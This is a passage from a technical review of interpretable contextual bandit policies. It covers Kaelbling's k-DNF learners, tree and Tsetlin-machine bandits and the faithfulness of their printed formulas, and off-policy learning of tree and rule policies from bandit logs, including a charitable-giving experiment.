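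Kaelbling (1990), in *Learning Functions in K-DNF from Reinforcement*, designed bandits for policies in k-DNF, meaning DNF formulas with any number of clauses and at most k literals in each. The shop's n ∨ (m ∧ w) is in 2-DNF, because its longest clause has two literals. The bandit takes action 1 when the formula is true and action 0 otherwise.

Limiting clause length keeps the number of candidates manageable. Thirty features allow about 200 trillion clauses of any length, but only 1,740 with exactly two literals and 32,480 with exactly three. The number of clauses with k literals is 2^k times the number of ways to pick k features, so a bandit can keep a separate record for each candidate if k is small. Clauses of exactly k literals are enough, because a shorter clause is an OR of longer ones: n is the same as (n ∧ m) ∨ (n ∧ ¬m). A small k may also help readers. Kaelbling's fuller account,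 *Associative Reinforcement Learning* (1994), cites experiments in which the number of conditions people had to consider together predicted well how hard a concept was to learn.

The main algorithm, IEKDNF, keeps four counts for each clause: how often the bandit has taken each action while the clause was true, and how often each action then earned a reward of 1. For a new context, it looks at the clauses that are true and takes action 1 if at least one of them passes two tests:

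- Action 1 has a higher upper confidence bound on its reward than action 0.
- A significance test rejects the hypothesis that both actions have the same success rate.

The significance test is there because the clauses are joined by OR. In an irrelevant clause the two bounds are almost equal, and the lead changes back and forth by chance. Whenever action 1 happened to lead, that single clause would make the whole formula true. The test statistic is

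z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ),

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates of the two actions, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of trials, and p is the success rate of all the trials together. Suppose 300 phone users at the weekend have seen each of the shop's offers, and 10% bought after seeing A and 16% after seeing B. Then z is about 2.2. Kaelbling's thresholds ranged from 1 to 3.5, depending on the task. At a threshold of 1, the clause m ∧ w enters the formula. At 2.5 it has to wait until about 400 customers have seen each offer.

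An analyst can print the policy at any moment by joining all the clauses that currently pass both tests. The printed formula is faithful because the bandit uses it to act, except in an initial phase when it tries each action a minimum number of times. The formula includes exploration, so it describes what the bandit will do next, which may not be what it currently estimates to be best. For example, a clause might have 10,000 trials of action 0, half of them successful, and 20 trials of action 1, a quarter of them successful. With the settings Kaelbling used on the first task below, the upper bounds are 0.52 for action 0 and 0.58 for action 1, and the test rejects equality, so the clause joins the formula even though the data favour action 0.

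Kaelbling also tested LARCKDNF, which feeds the truth values of all k-literal clauses into a linear learner. It adds up the clauses' weights instead of joining the clauses with OR, so it has no logical formula to print directly.

The trials used three simulated tasks:

- **Task 1** has three features and the target formula (i₀ ∧ i₁) ∨ (i₁ ∧ i₂). The right action succeeds 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%.
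- **Task 2** has three features and a formula that is true unless all three have the same value. The right action succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%.
- **Task 3** has ten features and the formula i₂ ∧ ¬i₅. When it is true, action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 0 50%. When it is false, the figures are 60% and 80%.

The table gives the average reward per step over 100 runs of 3,000 steps.

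| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate record for every context | 0.583 | 0.897 | 0.721 |
| Linear learner | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Neural network | 0.546 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| LARCKDNF | 0.578 | 0.890 | 0.747 |
| IEKDNF | 0.579 | 0.890 | 0.794 |
| Random choice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.825 |

With three features, keeping a separate record for every context works slightly better than using clauses. With ten features there are 1,024 contexts, each seen about three times in a run, and separate records become the worst method while IEKDNF is clearly the best. The comparison favours IEKDNF, since k was set to 2 and every target formula fits in 2-DNF. Kaelbling tuned every method's settings to each task, but the neural network was hard to tune, and on the first two tasks it was still improving when the runs ended.

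On task 3, IEKDNF found the right clause early, then got slightly worse as it added unnecessary ones. Kaelbling attributes this to chance fluctuations among the 180 candidates, but the rewards probably contributed too. For example, the clause i₂ ∧ i₇ is unrelated to i₅, and half of the contexts it covers satisfy the target formula. If the bandit tries both actions equally often in all of these contexts, action 1 succeeds 75% of the time and action 0 only 65%. Action 1 therefore looks better under this clause, although it is the wrong choice in half of the contexts.

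The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose the advantages in the shop's table are the true ones and customers have seen both offers equally often in every context. Among phone users on weekdays, B is better by 0.07 for new customers and worse by 0.03 for returning ones, so it is better by 0.02 on average. With enough data, the formula will therefore include m ∧ ¬w as well as m ∧ w and the four clauses that contain n. It simplifies to n ∨ m, which gives B to returning phone users on weekdays, when A is better by 0.03. The cruder rule "B for new customers" loses only 0.01, in a different context. Setting k to 3 solves the problem, but each clause then covers only one of the eight contexts, so the bandit no longer generalises. Because a short clause pools different contexts, a bandit that relies on 2-literal averages may be unable to learn a policy even when the policy fits in 2-DNF.

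For more than two actions, Kaelbling suggests encoding the action in several bits and learning each bit with its own module. Four offers, for example, would need two bits. The result would be a readable formula for each bit, so a manager who wanted the rule for one offer would have to combine the two formulas.

### Trees that the bandit resamples or puts to a vote

Decision trees are an obvious alternative to clauses, but the ways tree bandits explore tend to leave no single tree that a person could read.

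Tree Bootstrap, the Thompson sampling method of Elmachtoub and colleagues, refits every arm's tree in each round, so the trees used for one decision are replaced before the next. An analyst can fit one tree per arm to the full data, but those trees define a greedy policy and are not the ones that made the decisions. Each tree predicts the success rate of only one arm, so a rule for choosing among arms has to compare leaves across trees, and four trees with eight leaves each have up to 4,096 combinations of leaves.

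A faster version of the algorithm, TreeHeuristic, is easier to read. It keeps one tree per arm, fitted to all of that arm's data, and randomises only the success rate in the leaf that the current customer reaches. If the customer's leaf has 30 successes in 100 trials in one arm's tree and 25 in 100 in another's, the first arm gets the higher draw about 78% of the time. An analyst can read the splits and attach the probabilities to them. On four public datasets, TreeHeuristic earned at least as much reward as Tree Bootstrap.

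*Random Forest for the Contextual Bandit Problem* (Féraud, Allesiardo and colleagues, 2016) presents Bandit Forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees from yes-or-no features. At each branch, it looks for the feature that gives the highest reward when the best arm is chosen separately for yes and for no, and it discards a feature once the data show that another is better. When the trees are complete, each votes for an arm, and the algorithm chooses the arm with the most votes.

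They also tested Bandit Tree, a single tree without randomisation. On a forest-cover dataset with 94 yes-or-no features, they averaged results over ten trials of ten million steps each. A forest of 100 trees had lower regret than the single tree at every depth they tried, so using one readable tree means accepting less reward. In the comparisons with other algorithms, the trees had depths between 10 and 18. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves and one of depth 18 can have 262,144, so even a single tree is too large to read at those depths.

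### How a Tsetlin machine builds its clauses

In *Tsetlin Machine for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems*, Seraj, Sharma and Granmo (2022) built a bandit from Tsetlin machines, which learn clauses of any length. They call it the first work they know of to learn a contextual bandit's choices in propositional logic, although Kaelbling's work appeared more than thirty years earlier.

The machine's smallest part is a Tsetlin automaton, a counter that holds a whole number from 1 to 2N. Every clause has one automaton for each literal. The clause includes a literal if that literal's automaton is above N and excludes it otherwise. The shop has six literals (n, m, w and their negations), so each clause has six automata. In the clause m ∧ w, the automata for m and w are above N and the other four are at N or below.

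Half of the clauses have positive polarity and vote for output 1, while the other half have negative polarity and vote for 0. Only clauses that are true in the current context vote. The machine subtracts the negative votes from the positive ones to get a vote sum v and outputs 1 if v is zero or more.

The machine learns from one example at a time by moving the automata up or down one step. In the bandit, an example is a context together with the reward, 1 or 0, that the arm earned. After a reward of 1, positive clauses can receive Type I feedback and negative clauses Type II. After a reward of 0, it is the other way round. The effect on a literal depends on whether the clause and the literal are true in this context, and on a setting s:

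| Clause and literal | Type I feedback | Type II feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clause true, literal true | One step towards inclusion, with probability (s − 1)/s | No change |
| Clause true, literal false | One step towards exclusion, with probability 1/s | One step towards inclusion |
| Clause false | One step towards exclusion, with probability 1/s | No change |

Type I feedback makes a true clause match the current context more closely, and slowly removes literals from clauses that are false. A higher s produces longer, more specific clauses. Type II feedback corrects a clause that voted the wrong way. It makes the clause more likely to include literals that are false in the current context, and once the clause includes one of them, it is no longer true there.

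Suppose the machine for offer B has s = 5 and a positive clause that so far contains only m. A returning customer on a phone at the weekend sees B and buys. The clause is true, so Type I feedback moves the automata for the true literals ¬n, m and w towards inclusion, each with probability 0.8, and those for the false literals n, ¬m and ¬w towards exclusion, each with probability 0.2. Later, a returning customer on a phone on a weekday sees B and doesn't buy. The clause is true again, but its vote is now wrong, so Type II feedback moves n, ¬m and w one step towards inclusion. Earlier weekend purchases have already raised w, so w is likely to pass N first. The clause then becomes m ∧ w, which is false for weekday customers, so Type II feedback no longer changes it in such cases.

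Not every clause gets feedback on every example. The probability is

(T − v)/2T after a reward of 1, and (T + v)/2T after a reward of 0,

where T is a setting called the voting margin and the machine limits v to the range from −T to T. With T = 1,000 and v = 800, a clause gets feedback with a probability of 10% after a reward of 1 and 90% after a reward of 0. As the vote sum for a pattern approaches T, the machine stops assigning more clauses to it, which leaves the rest free to learn other patterns. A large T therefore means that many votes accumulate behind the same pattern.

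Each clause also has a whole-number weight, the number of votes it casts. When a clause is true, Type I feedback raises its weight by one and Type II feedback lowers it by one, but not below zero. A clause with a weight of 30 acts like 30 copies of itself. Accurate clauses gain enough weight to settle a decision with little help, while inaccurate ones influence one only in groups.

### One machine for each arm

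The bandit has a separate Tsetlin machine for each arm, trained only on the contexts in which that arm was chosen. One version is epsilon-greedy, with a small fixed ε. The other uses Thompson sampling as Tree Bootstrap does, but with Tsetlin machines in place of trees, so a run of 1,000 rounds with ten arms requires fitting 10,000 machines.

Each machine predicts whether its own arm will earn a reward, not whether that arm is better than the others. This works well when exactly one arm is right in each context, but less well in the shop example. If one visitor in ten buys, a machine that classifies visits correctly outputs 0 for both offers in nearly every context. Only the sizes of the two vote sums can then show which offer is better.

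Seraj and colleagues tested the bandit on nine datasets. Seven are classification tasks: flower species (Iris), breast cancer, occupations (Adult), forest cover (Covertype), space shuttle data (Statlog), handwritten digits (MNIST) and an artificial logic problem (Noisy XOR). Each class is an arm, and the reward is 1 for picking the correct class and 0 otherwise. The other two datasets cover film ratings and article clicks, and the rewards for most of their user and item pairs are unknown. The researchers estimated these missing rewards with a standard matrix method, then gave a reward of 1 to the item with the highest estimate for each user and 0 to the rest.

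The results for each dataset are averages over ten runs of 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. The Thompson sampling version had the highest mean reward on eight datasets, ahead of Tree Bootstrap, LinUCB, and epsilon-greedy bandits based on logistic regression and neural networks. LinUCB did better on Covertype. The clause learner's epsilon-greedy version was competitive but did not win overall, so some of the Thompson sampling version's advantage may come from how it explores.

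The results are encouraging, but the paper reports no error bars, according to its conference checklist, so where the curves are close, the lead could be due to chance. Except in Noisy XOR, where 40% of the labels are flipped, the rewards come from a fixed right answer for each case, which makes them far less noisy than a shop's rewards.

### Testing the printed formulas

To make the bandit readable, Seraj and colleagues join the clauses of each arm's machine with OR and simplify the result, which gives one DNF per arm. They write that a reader can plug in the input values to see which arm the bandit selects. Their example is the Iris dataset, which covers three species and has four measurements of each flower. Each measurement becomes four bits, making 16 in total, numbered here x1 to x16.

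| Arm | Clauses with one literal | Longer clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x3, x10, x14, x15 | None |
| 2 | ¬x1, x8, ¬x9, x12, ¬x13, ¬x14, x16 | Two, with 7 and 8 literals |
| 3 | ¬x10, ¬x11, ¬x15 | Two, with 3 and 10 literals |

If x10 is true and x1 and x15 are false for a flower, the formulas for all three arms are true, so they do not pick an arm. The literal x10 satisfies the formula for arm 1, ¬x1 the formula for arm 2, and ¬x15 the formula for arm 3. If the bits are in the order of the measurements, these three belong to different measurements, and the encoding allows the combination.

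This flower isn't an unlucky exception. Suppose the formula for arm 1 is false. Then x10 and x14 are both false, which makes the formulas for arms 3 and 2 true. It follows that the formula for arm 2 can never be the only true one, and neither can the formula for arm 3. Checking all 65,536 combinations of the sixteen bits gives the following totals:

| True formulas | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
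| All three | 53,794 | 82.1% |
| Exactly two | 11,717 | 17.9% |
| Exactly one (always arm 1) | 25 | 0.04% |

The shares would be different on the actual data because real flowers produce only some of these combinations. But the formulas cannot single out arm 2 or arm 3 for any possible flower.

The formulas printed for the article dataset have a similar problem. The formula for arm 4 is a single clause with 21 literals. The same clause, with its literals reordered, is one of the two clauses in the formula for arm 2. The formula for arm 2 is therefore true whenever the formula for arm 4 is true.

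Seraj and colleagues state in a parenthesis that when T is greater than 1, the bandit selects the arm with the largest net sum of votes. In their experiments, T ranged from 300 for breast cancer to 4,000 for MNIST, with 1,000 for Iris, which used 1,200 clauses. The bandit therefore made every greedy choice by the largest net sum, not by whether the formulas were true.

An OR keeps only the fact that at least one clause is true. It can't express how many clauses are true, how much weight they have, or how many votes count against the arm. Suppose the shop's two machines have these clauses:

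- For offer A, ¬n is worth 40 votes in favour and m ∧ w is worth 25 votes against.
- For offer B, m ∧ w is worth 30 votes in favour and ¬n is worth 5 votes against.

A returning customer on a phone at the weekend satisfies both ¬n and m ∧ w. A has a net sum of 15 and B has 25, so the bandit offers B. If an analyst writes down only the favourable clauses, the formula is ¬n for A and m ∧ w for B. Both formulas are true for this customer, so they don't show why the bandit chose B. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) uses the same net sum to measure a machine's confidence, and joining the clauses with OR discards that information too.

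Simplifying the formula can make the problem worse. In logic, x10 ∨ (x10 ∧ x11) is the same as x10, so a simplifier deletes the longer clause. If x10 has one vote and x10 ∧ x11 has 500, simplifying removes the clause that carried almost all the weight. This could explain why the Iris formulas contain so many single literals.

The main text reports no agreement rate between the formulas and the bandit's choices, though the researchers could easily have calculated one, since they had both the machines and the contexts. There is also some doubt about which policy the formulas describe, because they come from the Thompson sampling version, which fits new machines to new resamples in every round. Another round could produce different formulas.

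Seraj and colleagues anticipate a different objection, that any machine learning model can be turned into logic. They agree, but reply that the resulting formulas can be immense for competing models, while a trained Tsetlin machine reduces to simple expressions. They add that these expressions may grow with the number of features, and that there are fast ways to shorten them. The Iris formulas are short, but partly because they leave out the votes, and a simple expression is of little use if it doesn't determine which arm the policy chooses.

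The clauses are still informative, because an analyst can list each one with its weight and polarity and add up the votes for a given case. For Iris, that could mean up to 1,200 clauses for each of three arms. Another option is to compute the winning arm in every context and fit a tree to the results. The tree would give a rule that picks an arm, but it would again be a surrogate whose fidelity needs measuring.

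Seraj and colleagues acknowledge that contexts must be binarised, which loses information, and that they have not proved a bound on regret. They found that the bandit's performance changed little when they allowed between 4 and 16 bits per feature.

### Tsetlin machines since 2022

More recent work has improved the Tsetlin machine more than the bandit. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, November 2026) still cites the 2022 paper for the use of Tsetlin machines in contextual bandits. Its own contribution is relevant to any bandit that compares vote sums. A standard Tsetlin machine has no explicit measure of error to minimise, and its vote sums translate poorly into probabilities. The paper converts a vote sum v into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (1 + v/T)/2. On film reviews, the average gap between this score and the actual success rate was 0.093.

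They replace the standard feedback with a rule based on a loss function. For each clause, the machine calculates how much the loss would change if the clause's output were reversed. The larger the change, the more likely the machine is to update the clause. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gap on film reviews fell to 0.014, and accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.6%. Across six datasets, the gap was 3 to 11 times smaller than before. A bandit with one separately trained machine per arm should benefit from this, because it needs scores that are comparable across machines. But all six datasets were classification tasks with the correct labels available. The class with the highest weighted sum also still wins, so printing the clauses as an OR would lose just as much.

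*torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) presents a software library that trains Tsetlin machines and prints their rules. Its demonstration uses Noisy XOR, where the correct output depends on whether exactly one of two bits is true; the other ten bits are irrelevant. With 40% of the training labels wrong, a machine with 20 clauses and T = 15 recovered the rule and printed it as clauses such as "x0 and not x1". The 2022 bandit used 1,000 clauses and T = 700 on its version of the problem. This suggests that much smaller machines might be enough, although the demonstration had 5,000 reusable labelled examples, while the bandit had 1,000 rounds, each revealing the reward of only one arm.

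The library also supports a budget for clause size. When a true clause has more literals than the budget allows, the feedback that would normally reinforce it weakens it instead. The budget is a soft version of Kaelbling's k and could prevent clauses of 21 literals like those in the article dataset.

*Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines Under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*, presented at a 2026 conference, proves that a Tsetlin machine almost surely learns the AND and the OR of two bits when the training data contain no errors. Such results concern learning from labelled examples, so they don't provide the regret bound that the bandit lacks.

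Some researchers have used Tsetlin machines for full reinforcement learning. *Off-policy and on-policy reinforcement learning with the Tsetlin machine* (Gorji and Granmo, 2023) uses a version that outputs numbers to estimate the value of each situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 2021 work by Varma that combines Tsetlin machines with Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions. A master's thesis from the University of Agder, *The Potential and Limitations of the Tsetlin Machine in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that Tsetlin machines learned to balance a pole on a cart but did not master the video game Pong.

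*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2026) describes a newer approach that does not use Tsetlin machines. It trains a set of rules to choose actions and a neural network to judge how good the resulting situations are. On seven test environments, it matched or exceeded representative reinforcement learning methods. Because the network only guides the learning, a reader can look at the rules to find out why the system acted, without first having to copy a policy into rules.

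## Deriving rules from logged rewards

An analyst who only wants rules that earn high rewards may be able to derive them from the bandit's log, without copying the bandit or building a new one. Each row of the log holds a context, the arm the bandit chose, the reward, and the propensity, which is the probability that the bandit would choose that arm in that context. The analyst decides what kind of rule to allow, such as trees with two levels of tests, and searches for the rule with the highest estimated reward, regardless of which arm the bandit would have preferred.

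Each row of the log contains the reward for only one arm, so the analyst has to use data from a different policy to estimate the reward a rule would have earned. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

### Estimating a rule's reward

The simplest estimate is inverse-propensity weighting. It uses only the rows where the rule and the bandit choose the same arm, and divides each reward by its propensity. For a rule π and a log of n rows,

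V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[a_i = π(x_i)] · r_i / p_i,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The division makes up for the missing rows. If the bandit shows offer A to one in twenty customers of some kind, each customer who saw it counts as twenty.

Suppose a returning customer visits the shop on a phone at the weekend. The epsilon-greedy bandit usually shows B in this context, but this time it explores and shows A, with a propensity of 0.05, and the customer buys. The rule "B for new customers, A for others" also chooses A here, so the row contributes 1/0.05 = 20 to the sum. In a log of 1,000 rows, that one purchase raises the rule's estimated purchase rate by two percentage points. According to the bandit's reward model, the true difference in purchase rate between this rule and n ∨ (m ∧ w) is 0.125 percentage points, one-sixteenth of that increase.

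The two rules differ only for returning phone customers at the weekend, who make up about 125 of the 1,000 rows. About six of them saw A. If 10% of such customers buy after seeing A, there is a 53% chance that none of the six bought, which would make the estimate for A zero. A single purchase, weighted by 20, would make it 20/125, or 16%. If 10% buy after seeing A and 11% after seeing B, the shop would need about 680,000 rows to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a percentage point. If it assigned offers by coin toss, it would need about 134,000.

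The doubly robust score adds a reward model. For each row i and each arm a, it is

Γ_i(a) = f̂(x_i, a) + 1[a_i = a] · (r_i − f̂(x_i, a)) / p_i.

The first part is the model's prediction, and the second corrects it with the observed reward if the log has one for that arm. A rule's estimated reward is the average of Γ_i(π(x_i)) over all rows, including those where the bandit chose a different arm from the rule. If the model predicts a purchase rate of 0.10 for A, then A's score for the row above is 0.10 + 0.90/0.05 = 18.1. Without a purchase, it would be 0.10 − 0.10/0.05 = −1.9, and if the customer had seen B, it would be 0.10.

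Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that this kind of estimate is accurate if either the reward model or the model of the past policy is good. A bandit can record its own propensities, so estimates from its log can be accurate even with a poor reward model. But one lucky row still has a score of 18.1. Even a perfect reward model would cut the variance of the estimate for A by only about 10%, because whether a particular customer buys is mostly chance. The reduction is larger when the context predicts the reward well.

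The doubly robust score helps more when nobody recorded the propensities and the analyst has to estimate them. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) considers a case where the errors of the propensity and reward models shrink only as n^(−1/4). The regret bound for inverse-propensity weighting then shrinks at the same rate, while the bound for the doubly robust score shrinks as 1/√n. For 10,000 rows, these terms are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires predicting each row's reward with a model trained on other rows.

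Neither estimate can correct for an arm that had no chance of being chosen. Zhou and colleagues assume that every arm has at least some minimum probability in every context. UCB violates this assumption because it is deterministic.

### Exact search for shallow trees

Given the scores, Zhou and colleagues look for the tree π with at most k levels of tests that maximises Σ_i Γ_i(π(x_i)). Their algorithm relies on the fact that, once it has fixed the test at the root, the two branches are separate problems. Write R(k, S) for the highest total score that a tree with k levels can reach on a set of rows S. Then

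R(k, S) = max over tests of [ R(k − 1, S_yes) + R(k − 1, S_no) ]

R(0, S) = max_a Σ_{i in S} Γ_i(a).

The algorithm tries every feature and threshold at the root, solves each side the same way, and keeps the best combination. In the shop, a greedy learner can stop after testing n, but an exact search with three levels and accurate scores finds n ∨ (m ∧ w). With two levels, even the best tree gets one context wrong.

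Zhou and colleagues also wrote the problem as an integer program for a commercial solver. The solver took three hours on a laptop for 500 rows, ten features, three arms and two levels of tests. Their own tree search solved a problem with 1,000 rows in less than a second. They prove that, for a fixed depth, regret relative to the best tree of that depth shrinks as 1/√n, and that no method can achieve a better rate in general.

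The time an exact search takes grows steeply with tree depth. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, timed the standard software on 2,000 rows with ten continuous features and three arms. A two-level tree took 3.6 seconds and a three-level tree took 12 hours, about 12,000 times as long. With up to 2,000 distinct values per feature, a three-level tree has nearly 20,000 possible tests at the root, and each requires a two-level search on both sides. Meta's engineers rejected exact search because of this growth in running time.

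The faster version by Cussens and colleagues skips work that can't change the answer. After finding the best trees on both sides of one threshold, the algorithm moves the threshold slightly, so that a few rows switch sides. The total score can rise by at most the sum, over those rows, of the difference between their highest and lowest scores. If that increase would not beat the best tree so far, the algorithm skips the new threshold. It also stores solved subproblems for reuse, since testing m and then w leads to the same group of customers as testing w and then m.

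The 12-hour search now takes 14.4 minutes. For a three-level tree on 10,000 rows with 60 yes-or-no features and two arms, the time fell from 41 minutes to 5.5 seconds, a factor of about 450. Both versions find trees with the same total score. Large problems with continuous features are still slow. With 100,000 rows, 30 features and 20 arms, finding a tree with only two levels took 11.6 hours.

An exact search finds the tree with the highest estimated score, but the estimates contain noise. The search can easily place thresholds around a few rows that have weights of 20 and high rewards by chance, so the chosen tree's score is usually too high on the data used to select it. The analyst needs separate data to estimate the tree's future reward.

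### Searching for clauses with intervals

Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, search directly for a DNF policy instead of a tree. Each clause gives an interval for each feature, such as "age 20 to 60 and weight 50 to 80 kg", which defines a box, or a hyperbox when there are many features. The policy chooses one arm for anyone inside at least one box and the other arm for everyone else, so it handles only two arms. The analyst sets the maximum number of boxes, M. The search finds the intervals, so the features don't have to be binarised beforehand.

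Tschernutter and colleagues turn the problem into weighted classification. In terms of rewards, the objective is to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i w_i · 1[a_i ≠ π(x_i)], with w_i = Γ_i(a_i) − Γ_i(the other arm).

A rule incurs a penalty of w_i when it chooses a different arm from the one logged in row i. If the reward model predicts 0.10 for A and 0.11 for B, the weekend purchase after A has a weight of about 18. The same visit without a purchase has a weight of about −2, so choosing B there improves the rule's score. The logged arm serves as a label, and the reward determines whether matching it improves or worsens the score.

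With n rows there can be up to 2^n different boxes, so the algorithm starts with a few. It solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which a policy may include a fraction of a box. The solution also gives a value for each row, which measures how much the objective would improve if a new box covered that row. The algorithm uses these values to find the most useful missing box, adds it, and solves the problem again, repeating until no missing box would help. This method is called column generation. If the solution still contains a fraction of a box, the algorithm takes the largest such box and splits the problem into one version with it and one without.

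In principle, this search finds the best policy with M boxes, and with enough boxes and data, such policies can approximate any practical decision boundary. The experiments limited the search to 50 rounds of splitting, so it may sometimes have missed the optimum. In a simulation with four features, its policies had lower regret than decision lists, trees and a linear score, and they matched a neural network at larger values of M. The task suited boxes well because the better treatment depended only on whether the product of the four features was positive. Eight boxes describe the right policy exactly, while no feature is informative alone.

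Another dataset covered 1,056 patients from an HIV trial that compared one drug with a combination of two. The trial randomly assigned each treatment with substantial probability, so the estimates are much more stable than those from a bandit that has nearly stopped exploring. Nine out of ten medical practitioners said they would consider using the treatment rules.

### Rules that must respect constraints

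A rule with the highest estimated reward may still be unusable, for instance because it sells more seats than an aircraft has. Subramanian, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation*, add such limits to the search. Their method selects up to N rules from a large pool of candidates, each with a clause and an arm. If rule j covers the customers S_j and gives them arm q_j, its value is the sum of their estimated outcomes under that arm. The objective is

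maximise Σ_j value_j · z_j − c · (number of customers without a rule),

where z_j is 1 if the policy includes rule j and 0 otherwise. Every customer may fall under at most one selected rule, and a large penalty c discourages gaps.

To find new rules, the algorithm builds a graph with one layer for each feature and a final layer for the arms. A path through the graph picks a value in each layer or skips the feature, so each path is a rule. A new rule is worth adding if

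value_j − ( Σ_{i in S_j} λ_i + μ ) > 0,

where λ_i is what customer i already contributes under the current rules and μ is the value of one of the N places. A rule with a value of 500 is worth adding if its customers already contribute 450 and a place is worth 30. Finding the best such rule is a shortest-path problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Limits on a single rule, such as a maximum number of features, restrict the paths. Limits across rules, such as total demand, enter the main problem and change the prices.

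On six simulated pricing datasets, these policies earned 0.1% to 4.4% more than greedy trees with the same number of rules. The method also handled a million rows. On the strawberry data that Biggs and colleagues used, predicted revenue was 83% higher with 64 rules than with existing prices, compared with 66% higher for the earlier greedy tree. But predicted demand almost doubled, and a shop may not have enough stock to meet it. When the researchers allowed demand to change by at most 25%, the predicted gain fell to 47%. In another version, prices depended only on the shop and whether the customer had a loyalty card, and the predicted gain was still 65%. For an airline, the constraints mattered more than the gain because greedy rules exceeded seat capacity and would have let early bookers buy premium seats cheaply, leaving fewer for customers who pay more later.

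These results come from a demand model's predictions and don't use propensities. The search works with any estimate of outcomes, so an analyst with a bandit log could use doubly robust scores instead.

### Why bandit logs need special care

The guarantees for policy trees and hyperboxes assume independent rows, but the rows in a bandit's log are dependent because each reward affects which arms the bandit tries next. Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the bandit tries it a second time only if the first try paid. The recorded average is 0 a quarter of the time and has a mean of 0.875 the rest of the time, so its overall expectation is about 0.66 instead of 0.75. The estimate is too low because the bandit stops trying the arm after a reward of 0 and never collects the data that would correct it.

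Dividing by the right propensities removes this bias as long as none of them is zero. The right propensities are those the bandit used for each decision, which may be very different from the final policy's probabilities. Small propensities remain a problem, and many bandits reduce them over time. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, describe this with a lower limit of t^(−α) on the propensities in round t. The limit is constant if α is 0, but if α is 1/2, propensities can fall to 0.01 by round 10,000 and 0.001 by round one million, giving weights of 100 and 1,000.

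The best guaranteed regret of a policy learned from such a log shrinks as n^((α − 1)/2). Halving it takes four times as much data when α is 0 and sixteen times as much when α is 1/2. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore give later rows less weight when they fit a policy, according to how much the bandit's exploration had declined. They then evaluate each policy on rows logged after those used to fit it.

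One method is designed to estimate how much the best policy in a class would improve on a simple baseline, with a valid margin of error. A shop could use this to decide whether personalised rules are worth building. When applied to an adaptive experiment on job assistance in Jordan, the method gave generally more cautious estimates than the original study, but they confirmed that personalised assistance improved employment among Syrian refugees.

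A bandit can also stop exploring in the wrong places. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) points out that most bandit algorithms rely on a specific form of reward model, which may be wrong. If the shop's linear model underrates an offer for some group, the bandit seldom shows them that offer, so the log has the least data where the model is most wrong. Reporting uncertainty is especially important when logs are small. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (Ouyang, Gong and Bondell, 2026) develops a method for comparing several policies on small samples.

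### Choosing charities with a bandit and a tree

In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) ran a bandit on real participants, fitted a tree policy to its log, and tested the tree on new people. Participants answered questions about themselves and their political views, then saw one of eight charities. The reward was their rating, from −10 to 10, of how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to that charity.

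About 1,500 people took part in the learning phase, in ten batches. The first batch was assigned charities uniformly at random. Before each later batch, the bandit fitted 50 policy trees to resamples of the data, and the share of trees that chose a charity for a participant became the probability of assigning it, a method the researchers call TreeBagging. They also set a minimum probability of t^(−1/16)/8, which fell to about 8% by the end of the phase, so no inverse-probability weight exceeded about 13.

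To fit the final tree, they kept the four charities that the bandit's trees chose most often: Greenpeace, the National Rifle Association (NRA), Planned Parenthood and Black Lives Matter. They calculated doubly robust scores with reward models trained only on earlier participants, and ran an exact tree search. To choose the depth, they fitted trees of different depths to the first 80% of the data and compared their estimated rewards on the remaining 20%. The main text lists the candidate depths as one and two, but an appendix lists them as one to three. They then refitted a tree of the best depth to all the data. In a pilot, a tree with one level scored higher on held-out data than one with three levels (6.89 versus 6.28).

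The evaluation phase had about 1,500 new participants. The tree policy's estimated average rating was 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single charity. The difference of 0.97 had a standard error of 0.30. The gain was very uneven across the tree's groups:

| Charity the tree assigned | People | Estimated gain over Greenpeace |
|---|---|---|
| NRA | 437 | +4.26 |
| Black Lives Matter | 461 | −0.31 |
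| Planned Parenthood | 125 | −2.14 |

The NRA branch produced the whole gain. By these estimates, a simpler rule that kept this branch and showed everyone else Greenpeace would have gained about 1.2, but it would need another test because it would be chosen using these same results. The experiment's design also favoured personalisation. The researchers left out the Salvation Army, which both liberals and conservatives liked, because trees did not clearly beat showing it to everyone in a second pilot.

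To compare ways of collecting data, Athey and colleagues ran more than 1,000 simulations per setting, based on the second pilot. These are the results for the setting with the largest differences between participants:

| How the data were collected | Average regret during the experiment | Value of the tree learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 5.55 | 6.03 |
| Thompson sampling | 4.18 | 5.99 |
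| TreeBagging with a minimum probability | 4.44 | 6.10 |

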